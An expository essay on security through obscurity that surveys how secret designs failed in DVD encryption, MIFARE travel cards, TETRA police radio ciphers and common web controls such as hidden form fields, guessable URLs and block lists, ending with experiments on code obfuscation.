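Designers can avoid the problem by making the secret expire. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords with an expiry date or a limited number of uses. A modern equivalent is a six-digit login code that lasts 30 seconds. An attacker who makes ten guesses a second can try 300 of the million possible codes in that time, which gives him a 0.03% chance of success. Any single code is therefore likely to hold even if nobody notices the attack. But if he can keep requesting new codes, his overall chance of success grows, reaching 50% after about 2,300 codes, or some 19 hours.

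Spafford's defence of obscurity in *Security Through Obscurity* fits Schwartau's rule. Obscurity can lengthen protection time by making attackers do more work, and their probing can shorten detection time if somebody is watching for it.

Spafford also describes security that relies mainly on secrecy as "brittle", a term he borrows from the security writer Bruce Schneier, because little or no protection remains once attackers discover the mechanism. An attacker who keeps quiet about the discovery can go on using it until the owners find out, so the protection time ends without the owners knowing. Spafford recommends defence in depth, which lets a system survive the exposure of one flaw until someone repairs it. He objects to owners trying to keep a flaw secret indefinitely, but his argument is compatible with keeping it secret until it is repaired.

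Anthropic and OpenAI are relying on that kind of temporary secrecy for the weaknesses they found in 2026. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods while organisations change over. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The delay is long enough to protect a system if its owner finishes changing over before an attacker makes the same discovery, but nobody can calculate how long an attacker will take. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

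Changing the encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied. The US National Security Agency warns, in an advisory quoted by Tsai, that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. In Eisele's example, a company sends a partner a design every Friday and needs each one to stay confidential for ten years. Anyone who saves the encrypted file today and obtains the private key within that time can read it. There may be no break-in to detect, and no reaction can take the copy back, so the protection time for these files has to be the full ten years.

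## Why is a control fragile when its mechanism must stay secret?

A mechanism is harder to keep secret than a key, and losing it does more damage, for five reasons:

- Every copy of the product contains the secret, so anyone who buys one can take it apart and look.
- All copies share the mechanism, so one disclosure defeats every one of them.
- The owner cannot replace a mechanism as easily as a key.
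- Few people have checked the mechanism, so it may have faults that outsiders would have noticed.
- The owner may not learn that the secret is out, because whoever works it out can keep quiet and use it.

Unlike the other four reasons, the lack of checking can leave a mechanism weak even while it stays secret. All five reasons appear in the histories of DVD encryption, a travel card chip, and police radio.

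### The scrambling system on DVDs

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypts the films on commercial DVDs. The electronics and film industries introduced it in 1996 so that only licensed players could play the discs. The licence obliged manufacturers to keep the algorithm and their keys secret.

CSS had a sensible plan for leaked keys. Each disc had its own disc key, which a player needed to decrypt the film. The disc carried about 400 copies of this key, each encrypted with a different player key, and each manufacturer had its own player keys. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave the matching copy off future discs. The compromised player would then fail on new films, but other manufacturers' players would still work.

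The DVD encryption algorithm stayed secret for about three years. In 1999 a small group of programmers worked it out by examining a software player from the company Xing, which had not hidden its player key properly. In October one of them, a Norwegian teenager named Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, which made unencrypted copies of films from a disc. Its source code was circulating by the end of the month.

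Everyone who had installed Xing's player already had the algorithm and a working key on their computer. The secrecy of CSS therefore depended on its least careful licensee. One lapse by Xing exposed the algorithm in every DVD player in the world, including more than five million that manufacturers had shipped to American dealers by the end of 1999.

The studios could still have dropped Xing's key from new discs. With a sound cipher, this would have limited the damage to discs already on sale. But within weeks another programmer, Frank Stevenson, published an analysis showing that attackers did not need a player key at all, so changing player keys could not fix the problem. A CSS key has only 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in under two weeks. Stevenson found much faster methods. Anyone who knew a few bytes of the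 unencrypted film had to try only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities. Each disc also carried a value for checking the disc key, and from this he could recover the key in about 2²⁵ steps, which took an ordinary PC less than 20 seconds.

In 2000, film studios won a court order in New York that stopped a hacker magazine from distributing DeCSS. In California, the body that licensed CSS sued people who had posted the code, arguing that it was a trade secret. During the case, the body's lawyers accidentally put the code in the public court file. A California appeals court reversed an injunction against one defendant in 2004 because it saw no good evidence that the code was still secret when he posted it.

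The industry never replaced the DVD cipher because existing players could not have played discs that used a new one. The next format, Blu-ray, launched in 2006 and uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public cipher, with 128-bit keys. Attackers did not break AES, but within a year they had read keys from the memory of software players. The licensing body cancelled those players' keys, and users had to update the players before they could play new films. Attackers later extracted more keys. A public cipher cannot protect a key stored on the attacker's own machine, but the industry could respond by changing Blu-ray keys instead of abandoning the format.

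### The chip in travel cards

MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip card from 1994. Transport companies used it for fares, as with London's Oyster card, and employers used it for door passes. By 2008 its maker, the Dutch company NXP, had sold about a billion. The card and the reader use a cipher called CRYPTO1, which NXP kept secret, to prove to each other that they know the same 48-bit key.

CRYPTO1 was better hidden than CSS, because it existed only as circuits inside chips and there was no program to examine. It stayed secret for about 13 years. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' conference in Berlin that they had recovered it from a card. They and their colleagues had dissolved the plastic, polished away the chip's layers, photographed each one under a microscope and used software to recognise the circuits. A few months later a group at Radboud University reconstructed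 the cipher without opening the chip, mainly by studying how cards and readers responded to each other.

The cipher they found was weak in several ways. Its 48-bit key was short even for the 1990s. Each card was supposed to produce a fresh random number for every exchange, so that an attacker could not reuse an old one. But it could produce only 65,536 numbers, in a fixed order that restarted whenever the card received power, so an attacker who controlled the timing could get the same number twice. The cipher's structure also let an attacker work out a key in pieces instead of trying all 281 trillion possible keys. The Nijmegen group could recover a key in less than a second from one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. Someone with the key could copy a card or restore money already spent from it.

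The Nijmegen researchers told NXP and the Dutch government about the flaws in NXP's chip in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication. In July the court refused, ruling that freedom of expression protected the article. It also found that any damage to NXP would come from making and selling a flawed chip, not from publishing the article. A ban would have achieved little by then, since Nohl's group had already recovered the cipher independently.

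Hoepman and Bart Jacobs, who led the Nijmegen group, had already made a general argument against closed systems in *Increased security through open source* (2008). They argue that a closed system's exposure, which they define as the likelihood of a successful attack, may look low while it is actually rising, because people who find flaws do not always report them. They limit the argument to ordinary computers and warn that different considerations may apply to embedded devices, whose software is hard to update. MIFARE Classic cards are an extreme case, since nobody can update the cipher in their chips.

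Operators therefore had to issue new cards, and many had to change their readers too. London began issuing Oyster cards with a different chip around the end of 2009. NXP sold a successor that could use AES. It also made a hardened version of the original for operators who wanted to keep their old readers, with better random numbers but the same cipher. In 2015 Carlo Meijer and Roel Verdult showed that an attacker could still recover keys from the hardened cards within minutes.

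### The ciphers in police radios

Meijer later turned to Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA), a two-way radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies use it. Midnight Blue, the Dutch security firm Meijer co-founded, describes it as the most widely used police radio system outside the United States, with users in more than 100 countries.

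ETSI published most of the standard but kept secret its four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, and its algorithms for proving identity and managing keys. A manufacturer could get the algorithms only by signing a non-disclosure agreement and promising to build in defences against reverse engineering.

These defences delayed the researchers but did not stop them. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe extracting the algorithms from an ordinary Motorola radio. The radio stored them encrypted and decrypted them only inside a protected area of its processor. The team exploited flaws in the radio's other software to run their own code, then deduced the decryption key from tiny differences in processing time. Each radio held only one of the ciphers, but the team obtained TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 from versions of the radio's software that other people had posted online. They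 did not recover TEA4, which hardly anyone uses.

According to its own timeline, Midnight Blue started work in January 2021 and reported to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that December. A small team on a grant thus took less than a year to uncover algorithms that ETSI had kept secret for over two decades and that manufacturers had put into millions of devices.

#### An 80-bit key with 32 bits of strength

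The worst of the ciphers' weaknesses was in TEA1, which ETSI approved for general use and many operators of pipelines, railways and power grids rely on. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it. Meijer and colleagues tried all 2³² possibilities in 52 seconds on a single 2016-model graphics card. At that rate, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

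The compression was deliberate, and Midnight Blue calls it a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected that word in its first public response, saying that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* (Alich, Askeland et al.) considers the label debatable, but points out that a plain 32-bit key would have met the export rules without disguising the cipher's strength.

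In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, why nobody had told customers that the key was reduced to 32 bits. He answered that the algorithms were private and available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Manufacturers knew about the reduction, but the ETSI group that developed the rest of the standard found out only when the designers delivered the cipher. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded to such claims by carrying out the attack with a consumer laptop from 1998.

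#### Flaws outside the ciphers

The researchers rated one other weakness as critical, and it affects every TETRA cipher. A radio combines the key with the network's current time to produce the stream of bits that encrypts a message. The stream must never repeat, because two messages encrypted with the same stream reveal information about each other. But radios accepted the time from broadcasts that anyone could imitate, so an attacker with a false base station could set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old stream. Meijer and colleagues note that anyone could have found this flaw in ETSI's public documents. They suspect the secrecy of the ciphers discouraged researchers from looking at TETRA at all.

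Another flaw was visible only to people who had the secret algorithms. When a radio and a network identify each other, each contributes a random number, and the two numbers help to produce the session key. The secret algorithms combined the two contributions in a way that let them cancel out, so an impostor who guessed the radio's number could force the session key to zero. To prevent this, the radio had to choose unpredictable numbers, but the specification did not include this requirement. The Motorola radio's numbers came only from its internal clock. The researchers rated the flaw as low severity because it does not let an attacker read traffic between the radio and the real network, but it shows how a secret design can mislead the engineers who build products around it.

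#### Who else knew?

After recovering the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum already had TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had found the same weakness in TEA1 but did not intend to publish it. So at least one unauthorised copy was circulating before Midnight Blue announced anything, and nobody has said publicly how many others there were.

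A leak was likely because there were so many authorised copies of the specifications. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a set of conference slides, lists manufacturers in many countries, including several that had merged or changed owners. It concludes that the most capable adversaries probably had the specifications already, through theft or a manufacturer in their own country.

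ETSI said in July 2023 that it knew of no attacks on working networks. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone who breaks TEA1 can eavesdrop without leaving a trace. When Zetter objected that an intelligence agency would not announce that it was exploiting the system, Murgatroyd agreed.

#### What replacement took

TEA1's users had no simple fix. Any change to the cipher would stop updated radios from communicating with old ones. Meijer and colleagues recommended moving to TEA2, but ETSI reserved it for European emergency services and a few other users. An operator with permission to change ciphers would have to update or replace every device, and could not securely run the old and new ciphers side by side during the change.

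ETSI had released three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, in October 2022, and at first it kept these secret too. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments had strongly recommended this. But in November, within months of the disclosure, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all the old and new radio ciphers, along with the authentication algorithms. It explained that secrecy had been normal when it designed TETRA, and that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used. The specifications came out in 2024, nearly three decades after the first version of the standard.

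Operators who could not yet change ciphers could add end-to-end encryption, which only the recipient's radio can undo and which ETSI had recommended as a remedy for TEA1. These encryption products were also secret, so Midnight Blue extracted one from a popular Sepura radio. WHY2025's *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, reports that one variant of the encryption cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. If a graphics card could test these keys as fast as it tested TEA1's, a thousand cards would need about ten days to try them all. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that export controls were apparently the reason again, and that suppliers had not made the reduction clear to customers. Operators who bought this encryption to make up for TEA1's hidden weakness may therefore have unknowingly bought a product that was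 also weakened.

Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) describes two further problems with the repairs. Some networks tried to reduce the risk by supporting TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher such as TEA3, but they use the same network keys for both, so an attacker can recover a key through TEA1 and use it to read traffic protected by TEA3. The risk ends only when the operator turns off TEA1 and then changes all the network keys. Midnight Blue also found that ETSI's fix for the repeated encryption stream did not prevent the attack.

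ETSI's *Additional security measures introduced in TETRA standards* (2026) lists countermeasures to several of these problems, including the sharing of keys between ciphers, and leaves users to decide how urgently they need them. It also states that the new TEA7 has reduced key strength so that manufacturers can export it. Alich and colleagues put the strength of its nominally 192-bit key at 56 bits. Exporters still have to sell some customers a weak cipher, but those customers can now find out how weak it is.

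### Was the leak to blame, or the design?

In each of these cases, attacks followed once a secret came out. The leaks alone may not explain the attacks, because the leak from the Motorola radio exposed strong ciphers as well as a weak one. A fairer way to judge whether leaks are to blame is to compare what happened to several secret ciphers once outsiders could study them.

| Cipher | Secret until | Key length | Attack on the cipher once the design was known |
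|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 1999 | 40 bits | Disc key in under 20 seconds |
| CRYPTO1 (MIFARE Classic) | 2007 | 48 bits | Key in under a second |
| TEA1 | 2023 | 80 bits, reduced to 32 | Reduced key in under a minute |
| TEA2 | 2023 | 80 bits | Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness |
| TEA3 | 2023 | 80 bits | Odd features, but no practical attack |
| SKIPJACK | 1998 | 80 bits | No practical attack on the full cipher |

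The ciphers in the last three rows remained strong after their designs became public, because an attacker still had to find an 80-bit key. A cipher can therefore survive a leak. The first three failed because their security depended too little on the key. The leak determined when the public learned of the weakness, and it made the attack available to many more people.

TEA3 is the most worrying of the ciphers that remain unbroken. Alich and colleagues found that the part of the cipher that processes the key splits unexpectedly into two halves, so its output starts to repeat after about 2⁴⁰ steps instead of a possible 2⁸⁰. This would allow a shortcut for about three-quarters of all keys if another input, derived from the network's time, were at least 32 bits long, but it is only 29. They also confirmed that a table inside the cipher contains one value twice and omits another, which Meijer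 and colleagues had thought might be an accident. In a normal public review, cryptographers would probably have questioned both features before anyone built radios that used the cipher.

Publication has also made TEA3's remaining strength easier to estimate. ETSI's 2026 report cites a calculation that just over a million graphics processors could try every key in about a year. Operators can use that figure to decide when to change ciphers. They had no comparable estimate while the design was secret.

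Secrecy also allows poor design to go uncorrected, because it keeps out people who might notice the faults. MITRE recommends publicly vetted algorithms for this reason, since they are likely to receive more analysis and testing. CRYPTO1 is the clearest example, because a competent outside reviewer would easily have spotted that it had only 65,536 possible random numbers.

TEA1 fits this explanation less well. Its designers were competent cryptographers who weakened it to satisfy export rules. Export rules at the time also favoured 40-bit keys like those of CSS. Open review would not have changed the rules, so it might not have produced stronger ciphers. But with open review, a power company in 1996 would have known that its 80-bit key provided only 32 bits of security, and could have added its own encryption or kept its controls off the radio network.

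These cases also do not show how often secret designs are bad. Researchers choose targets that look weak, and a broken cipher attracts more attention than one that resists attack. SKIPJACK came from an agency with many expert cryptographers, who could check each other's work in secret. A small company with a secret cipher usually doesn't have that kind of staff.

### Public designs have old flaws too

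Murgatroyd replied to the critics that all sorts of algorithms weaken with time, and that "lots of them have been public ones as well". He went too far when he added that, apart from the one in TEA1, the flaws were in TETRA's published protocol and not in the secret algorithms. The cancelling random numbers and a weakness that let eavesdroppers identify individual radios both depended on the secret authentication algorithms. But the repeated encryption stream, one of the two flaws rated critical, had been in public documents for years without anyone reporting it.

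An older example is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, who had helped formulate the principle of open design, published in 1978. It lets two computers confirm each other's identity and takes only a few lines to write down. Researchers studied it for 17 years before Gavin Lowe found in 1995 that an impostor could use one conversation to deceive the other party in a second conversation.

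TETRA's North American counterpart, Project 25, is a closer comparison because it supports public ciphers such as AES. In *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt*, Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues (2011) found weaknesses in its protocols, its products and their controls that routinely leaked information to eavesdroppers, so a sound public cipher had not made the whole system secure. But Project 25's users were warned 12 years before TETRA's users. Two systems are too few to prove that secrecy caused the delay, but a delay is what one would expect if secret ciphers deter researchers.

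The examples do show that publishing a design is not enough to make it safe. Publication lets people check a design, but someone still has to check it. Hoepman and Jacobs concede that there is no guarantee a qualified person will look. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites Bruce Schneier's similar warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. It is harder to say whether publication makes systems safer on balance.

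The reply that public designs also have flaws does not answer the other four reasons. Those flaws do not make a secret design harder to extract from a radio, or limit the damage from a disclosure to one copy. They do not make a secret cipher easier to replace, although public ciphers can be just as hard to replace, as RSA users learned in December 2026. They also do not help an owner discover that someone else knows the secret. Someone who finds a flaw in a public design can keep quiet about it too, but the design's owner has no secret design to lose and less reason to assume that silence means the design is safe.

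## Which common software controls fail once attackers learn how they work?

Midnight Blue needed most of a year to extract the police radio ciphers. Many controls in ordinary software take minutes to defeat, because the developer put them in something the attacker already has, such as a web page or an installed program. A web browser sends requests to a server, the computer that holds the site's data and carries out the requests. The site's owner controls only the server, so users can make their browsers send anything.

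### Hidden form fields

A web form can contain hidden fields, which the browser sends back to the server but does not display. Developers use them to carry information from one page to the next. Suppose a shop's order form stores the $400 price of a camera in a hidden field, and the server charges whatever price comes back with the order. A customer can then pay less by editing the field in their own copy of the page.

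A customer can get round a hidden price field once she knows it exists, and she can find it in the page's source code, which browsers show on request. She changes 400 to 4 and submits the form. The order has the right fields in the right format, so the server accepts it. The same trick works for every item in the shop and for every other shop that runs the same software. Some developers also put permissions in hidden fields, which lets a user change "customer" to "administrator" the same way.

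MITRE lists hidden form fields as an example of CWE-656, its catalogue entry for reliance on obscurity. The example comes from a 2006 flaw in Apache OFBiz, a free business software package. The forum in its online shop relied on hidden fields to set the type of each piece of content, so outsiders could create unauthorized types of content.

MITRE attributes many flaws of this kind to developers who did not consider that someone might use a modified browser. These developers assumed that nobody would change what the page does not show, rather than choosing obscurity as a strategy. The disclosure test still detects the problem because it depends on what an attacker needs, not on what the developer intended.

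The fix is for the server to look up the price or permission in its own records and ignore any value the browser sends.

### Checks that run only on the user's device

In November 2024, security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into the website that Subaru's staff used to manage its internet-connected cars. Subaru wanted employees to pass a second identity check after entering their password. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that the website showed this check as a box on top of the page. When the researchers deleted the box in their browser, every button behind it worked, because the server answered requests from anyone with a valid password, even if they had not passed the second check.

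The researchers had obtained the password through another flaw. The login page's code, which anyone could download, showed that the server would set a new password for any valid staff email address without requiring proof of identity. They found the names of Subaru engineers on LinkedIn, worked out the company's email format, and reached a real account on their fourth guess.

The box was the same for every employee, so it protected none of their accounts. One account gave access to almost every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a customer's surname and ZIP code, the researchers could see where the customer's car had been over the past year, to within five metres. They unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry writes that nobody had exploited it maliciously.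 The repair was much faster than replacing a radio cipher because Subaru had to change only its own server.

Curry had first tried to attack Subaru's customer app. He intercepted the command that unlocks a car and could read all of it, but he could not get the server to accept a command for someone else's car. The server checked whether he had permission, which stopped him even though he knew as much about how the app's commands worked as he later knew about the staff website.

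Developers should therefore make the server enforce every login step and use checks in the browser only to help honest users avoid mistakes.

A check on the server also has to be sound. *CVE-2024-12297* (2026), from the industrial network equipment maker Moxa, concerns network switches whose login page disclosed part of the logic for deciding who could log in. Both the browser and the switch checked the user, but attackers might still have guessed a password by trying many, or forged the value that proved they knew the password. Moxa classed this as CWE-656, reliance on security through obscurity. The label fits only partly, because the forgery would have exploited MD5, a public function that cryptographers have known to be weak since 2004. Hiding the login logic may have delayed attackers, but a stronger function would have withstood them even if they knew all of the logic.

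The company disclosed the flaw in one series of switches in January 2025. The 2026 advisory covers four more, so customers with those switches learned of the problem more than a year after attackers could have read about it.

### Passwords and keys built into programs

Developers sometimes write a password or encryption key into a program and have the program check for it, because this is an easy way to reserve a function for the maker's own engineers or for another part of the same product. An attacker may be able to find the value just by searching one copy of the program for readable text, and can then use it on every other copy.

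In January 2025 Moxa disclosed that several of its routers and network security devices had built-in login details. Only someone who already had an account with extensive rights could use them to bypass the account's limits and take complete control of a device.

A password can rely on obscurity even if it looks random and differs between installations. Exos 9300, a system that controls access to buildings, used such a password to connect to its central database. The program assembled it from the computer's name, a random string and fixed values that were the same in every installation. Every user of the computer could read the random string in its settings, so any of them who learned how the program assembled the password could calculate it, then read most of the database and change much of it.

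GeoVision, a maker of surveillance cameras, made a similar mistake with encryption. Its GV-IP Device Utility finds and manages the company's devices on a local network. When an administrator gives a command such as "reboot", the program sometimes broadcasts it to every machine on the network, together with the device's username and password. The program encrypts the username and password with a cipher that appears to derive from Blowfish, a public design, but it copies the key into the same message unencrypted. *GeoVision GV-IP Device Utility Device Authentication insufficient encryption vulnerability* (2026), by Talos, the Cisco research group that found the flaw, includes the code that builds the message.

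An eavesdropper therefore needs to know only the cipher and where the key is in the message to recover the password, which lets him change the device's settings or reset it completely. This key is not built into the program in the usual sense, but it has the same defect as a built-in key, because the attacker receives it along with what it should protect.

The CVE Program (2026), which keeps the official register of publicly known software flaws, filed this flaw under CWE-656 and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The record lists version 9.0.7 as fixed. In May the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported no known exploitation, although listening to a broadcast leaves little evidence.

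Few flaws carry the CWE-656 label. One database's copy of MITRE's entry lists 17, and two of those are the same GeoVision flaw under different numbers.

The label is also not always informative. GCVE's *BYD DiLink OS Incorrect encryption Implementation of system log dumps* (2025) reproduces the official record of a flaw in the entertainment system of BYD's electric cars. Someone with physical access to a car could bypass the encryption on its stored logs, which include personal information and the car's location. BYD had introduced the flaw in a patch for an earlier one. The record cites CWE-656 but misnames it "Incorrect Encryption Implementation", and does not explain what was obscure. The advice to use "secure key management" suggests that the key was badly protected, but the record is too brief to confirm this.

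Makers can avoid these problems by generating a separate secret for each device or user, storing it where other people cannot read it, and letting the owner change it.

### Unlisted and guessable addresses

First American, the second-largest title insurer in the United States, insures home buyers and lenders against problems with the ownership of a property. Its EaglePro application emailed the people involved in a sale a link to their documents. First American wanted only those people to see the documents, but the address was the only protection, so anyone who had the link could open them without logging in.

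Each of First American's web links to a document contained the document's number, and the numbers ran in sequence. Someone with one link could change a digit and see a stranger's document. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) alleged that this had exposed more than 850 million documents, tens of millions of which contained information such as Social Security numbers and bank details. The links never expired. The flaw lasted more than four years, and a program making 100 requests a second could have copied the whole collection in about 98 days.

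If the company had used the 120-bit random numbers that W3C's guidance recommends, only about one guess in 1.6 × 10²⁷ would have found any of the 850 million documents. But random numbers would not have prevented leaks. According to the charges, the company's testers discovered that Google had indexed more than 5,000 of the documents, so people could find them through an ordinary search.

Those testers reported the flaw in December 2018, and the manager responsible for EaglePro replied that the company should deal with it as soon as possible. The department alleged that the testers had looked at only ten exposed documents, found nothing confidential and rated the flaw as medium severity. Someone then entered it as low severity by mistake, which gave the company 90 days to fix it, a deadline it also missed. The flaw was still there in May 2019, when the journalist Brian Krebs told First American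 about it. Newsday reports that the company shut off outside access before Krebs published his article about the flaw.

Two regulators penalised First American. The SEC (2021), the American securities regulator, found that security staff had not told senior executives about the flaw before the company commented on it publicly. First American paid $487,616 without admitting or denying this finding. In November 2023 it agreed to pay New York another $1 million, according to a press release that Dissent (2023) reposted in *DFS Announces $1 Million Cybersecurity Settlement With First American Title Insurance Company*. New York's regulator had concluded that EaglePro lacked sufficient controls to keep unauthorised users out.

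The remedy is an old principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation: the system must check every request for every object against the requester's permissions. First American's server would then have asked users to log in and checked whether they were involved in the sale. The New York charges allege that security staff recommended a login in June 2019 and that senior management refused. According to the department, a year later the only control against employees sending confidential documents through EaglePro was an instruction not to.

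Web addresses can also be easy to guess when they aren't numbered. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes an economic forecast with each budget, and traders can profit from seeing it early. On 26 November 2025, its web developer uploaded the forecast to an area of the website that everyone involved believed to be private. WordPress, which ran the site, can hide scheduled material until publication. The Stack quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that this feature relies on authentication "rather than the obfuscation of the URL". But the OBR used an add-on that gave the file a predictable address, and a configuration mistake left that address open to the public.

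Anyone who had seen an earlier forecast could work out the new one's address. The BBC (2025) notes that the previous autumn's file name ended in "Oct_2024" and the new one's in "November_2025", with the same words before the date.

The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) reports, from server logs, 534 requests for the forecast file before it existed, starting the previous afternoon. An automated tool that tried the address every 60 to 90 seconds, with two long pauses, probably made 520 of them. It succeeded at 11:35, and Reuters began publishing figures six minutes later. The developer renamed the file at 12:07, but copies remained on a separate network of servers that the site used to handle heavy traffic. In all, users downloaded the complete forecast at least 24,701 times.

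The NCSC found no sign of hostile cyber activity. Readers had requested a file, and the server had sent it. This had probably happened before, because the logs contain 16 successful early requests for the March 2025 forecast. The NCSC could not check earlier forecasts because the logs went back only 12 months. The UK government's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) announced that the Treasury would publish the March 2026 forecast on GOV.UK, the government's main website.

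### Lists of forbidden inputs

A block list is a list of inputs that a program rejects while accepting everything else. For example, the developer of a social network may want to let users decorate their profiles without adding code that would run in visitors' browsers, so he writes a filter that removes the words and symbols he knows to be dangerous. An attacker usually cannot read or change the filter because it runs on the server, but the attacker only needs to find one dangerous input that the list omits.

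In October 2005 Samy Kamkar got code past a filter on MySpace, then one of the largest social networks. The filter removed the word "javascript", the name of the language browsers run, wherever it appeared in a profile. Kamkar found that some browsers would still run his code if he split the word with a line break. When other users looked at his profile, the code made their accounts send him a friend request and copied itself to their profiles. Within about 20 hours it had spread to more than a million accounts.

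Kamkar could test MySpace's filter without a copy of its list by editing his own profile, seeing what the filter had removed and trying again. A block list can therefore fail even if it stays secret. Suppose there are 100 ways to write a dangerous command and the list covers 95 of them. An attacker who knows the list succeeds on his first attempt, while one who tries the 100 versions in random order needs about 17 attempts on average. The main defect is the five missing versions. Keeping the list secret delays the attacker by only about 16 attempts, and even that delay ends once someone shares a version that works.

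Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite approach, in which a system refuses everything its rules don't explicitly permit. They credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that designers of a large system will always fail to consider some objects properly, so it matters a great deal how the system treats those objects. Mistakes are also easier to notice in a list of permitted requests, because they usually block a legitimate user, who complains. A mistake in a list of forbidden requests usually lets in someone who should have stayed out and who has no reason to report it.

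This kind of unnoticed failure can become large, as it did at First American. The company relied on employees to mark confidential files by hand, adding "SEC" to the file name, and told EaglePro users not to send out files with confidential information. An unmarked file looked safe to share, so the marks worked as a block list. According to the New York charges, the company held 753 million documents in April 2018, and employees had marked 65 million of them. In a random sample of 1,000 unmarked documents, 30% also contained confidential information. If that rate held for the rest, employees had missed about 206 million documents, more than three for each one they had marked.

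None of this depended on an attacker learning how the marks worked. If the company had instead required employees to mark documents that were safe to share, a forgotten mark would have inconvenienced a customer until someone added it.

The usual fix for a block list is to accept only inputs that match a description of what is allowed, such as a date in a date field. This is harder for free text such as comments, because nobody can list every legitimate one. A website can instead convert the special characters in a comment so that browsers display any code as text instead of running it.

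### What the five controls have in common

In most of these cases, the developer put the rule where an attacker could read or change it. The customer's browser held the price, the employee's browser held Subaru's second login step, and Moxa's devices held their own password. Part of First American's rule was in the web address it emailed to customers. Block lists are a partial exception because they usually stay on the server, but an attacker can keep rewriting his input until it passes the filter.

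The second shared feature is that the server did not check anything else. That missing check matters more than whether the attacker can see the rule. Curry could see the commands in Subaru's customer app, and a shopper can see the price on any order form, but neither can do harm with that knowledge if the server checks the request itself, so a hidden field or a browser check is a weakness only if the system relies on it.

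Ordinary use also does not reveal the gap. Honest customers do not edit prices, and employees who see a login box fill it in. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line, because normal use does not include attempts at improper access. EaglePro worked as its users expected from 2014 to 2018 while exposing the whole collection. The OBR's March forecast leaked, but the leak prompted no changes at the office before November.

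Even a deliberate test can miss how serious a flaw is if it is too brief. By the April 2018 figures, about 36% of First American's documents were confidential. A random sample of ten would have had only about a 1% chance of containing no confidential documents, so the ten the testers examined were probably not typical of the rest. Changing one digit in an address was enough to find the flaw, but the testers needed a larger sample to judge its severity.

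## How long does hiding a mechanism hold attackers up?

The ciphers in police radios stayed secret for decades, while an attacker can find a hidden form field in minutes. These examples do not show how long secrecy delayed attackers, because nobody knows when they would have broken the same systems if the designs had been public. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, suggest this difficulty may help explain why rigorous empirical studies of the subject are lacking.

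An experiment can measure the delay by giving similar people the same task with and without the hiding. Researchers have run such experiments on parts of the question, mainly with obfuscated code and decoy computers.

### Experiments on obfuscated code

Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, measured the effect of code obfuscation, which makes a program harder to read without changing what it does. They ran five experiments with 74 students at four universities in Italy and Britain.

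The students attacked two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat program, each with just over 1,000 lines of code. They worked from decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from the finished program, because a real attacker would not have the original source code. Each student had one session of up to two hours for each program, in which they answered two questions about how it worked and then tried to make two changes, such as giving the car unlimited fuel or putting a false time on every chat message. The researchers tested whether the changes worked.

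Ceccato and colleagues tried two methods of obfuscation. Identifier renaming replaces the names in a program with meaningless ones, so a reader can no longer find the code for the fuel gauge by searching for "fuel". Opaque predicates are conditions that always give the same answer, added to the program to create fake branches. A reader cannot easily tell what the answer is, so he does not know which branch is real. Adding them roughly tripled the length of the code.

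Three of the experiments compared plain code with obfuscated code. The table gives the results for the changes.

| Method and students | Successful changes, plain code | Successful changes, obfuscated code | Average time for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 master's students | 15 of 18 (83%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11.4 minutes, then 14.8 |
| Renaming, 22 PhD students | 33 of 38 (87%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4.5 minutes, then 9.9 |
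| Opaque predicates, 16 master's students | 21 of 32 (66%) | 22 of 28 (79%) | 5.6 minutes, then 8.6 |

Renaming reduced the success rate in both groups that tried it, and it doubled the time that successful PhD students needed. The master's students also took longer, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. The average times leave out everyone who failed, so they probably understate the delay.

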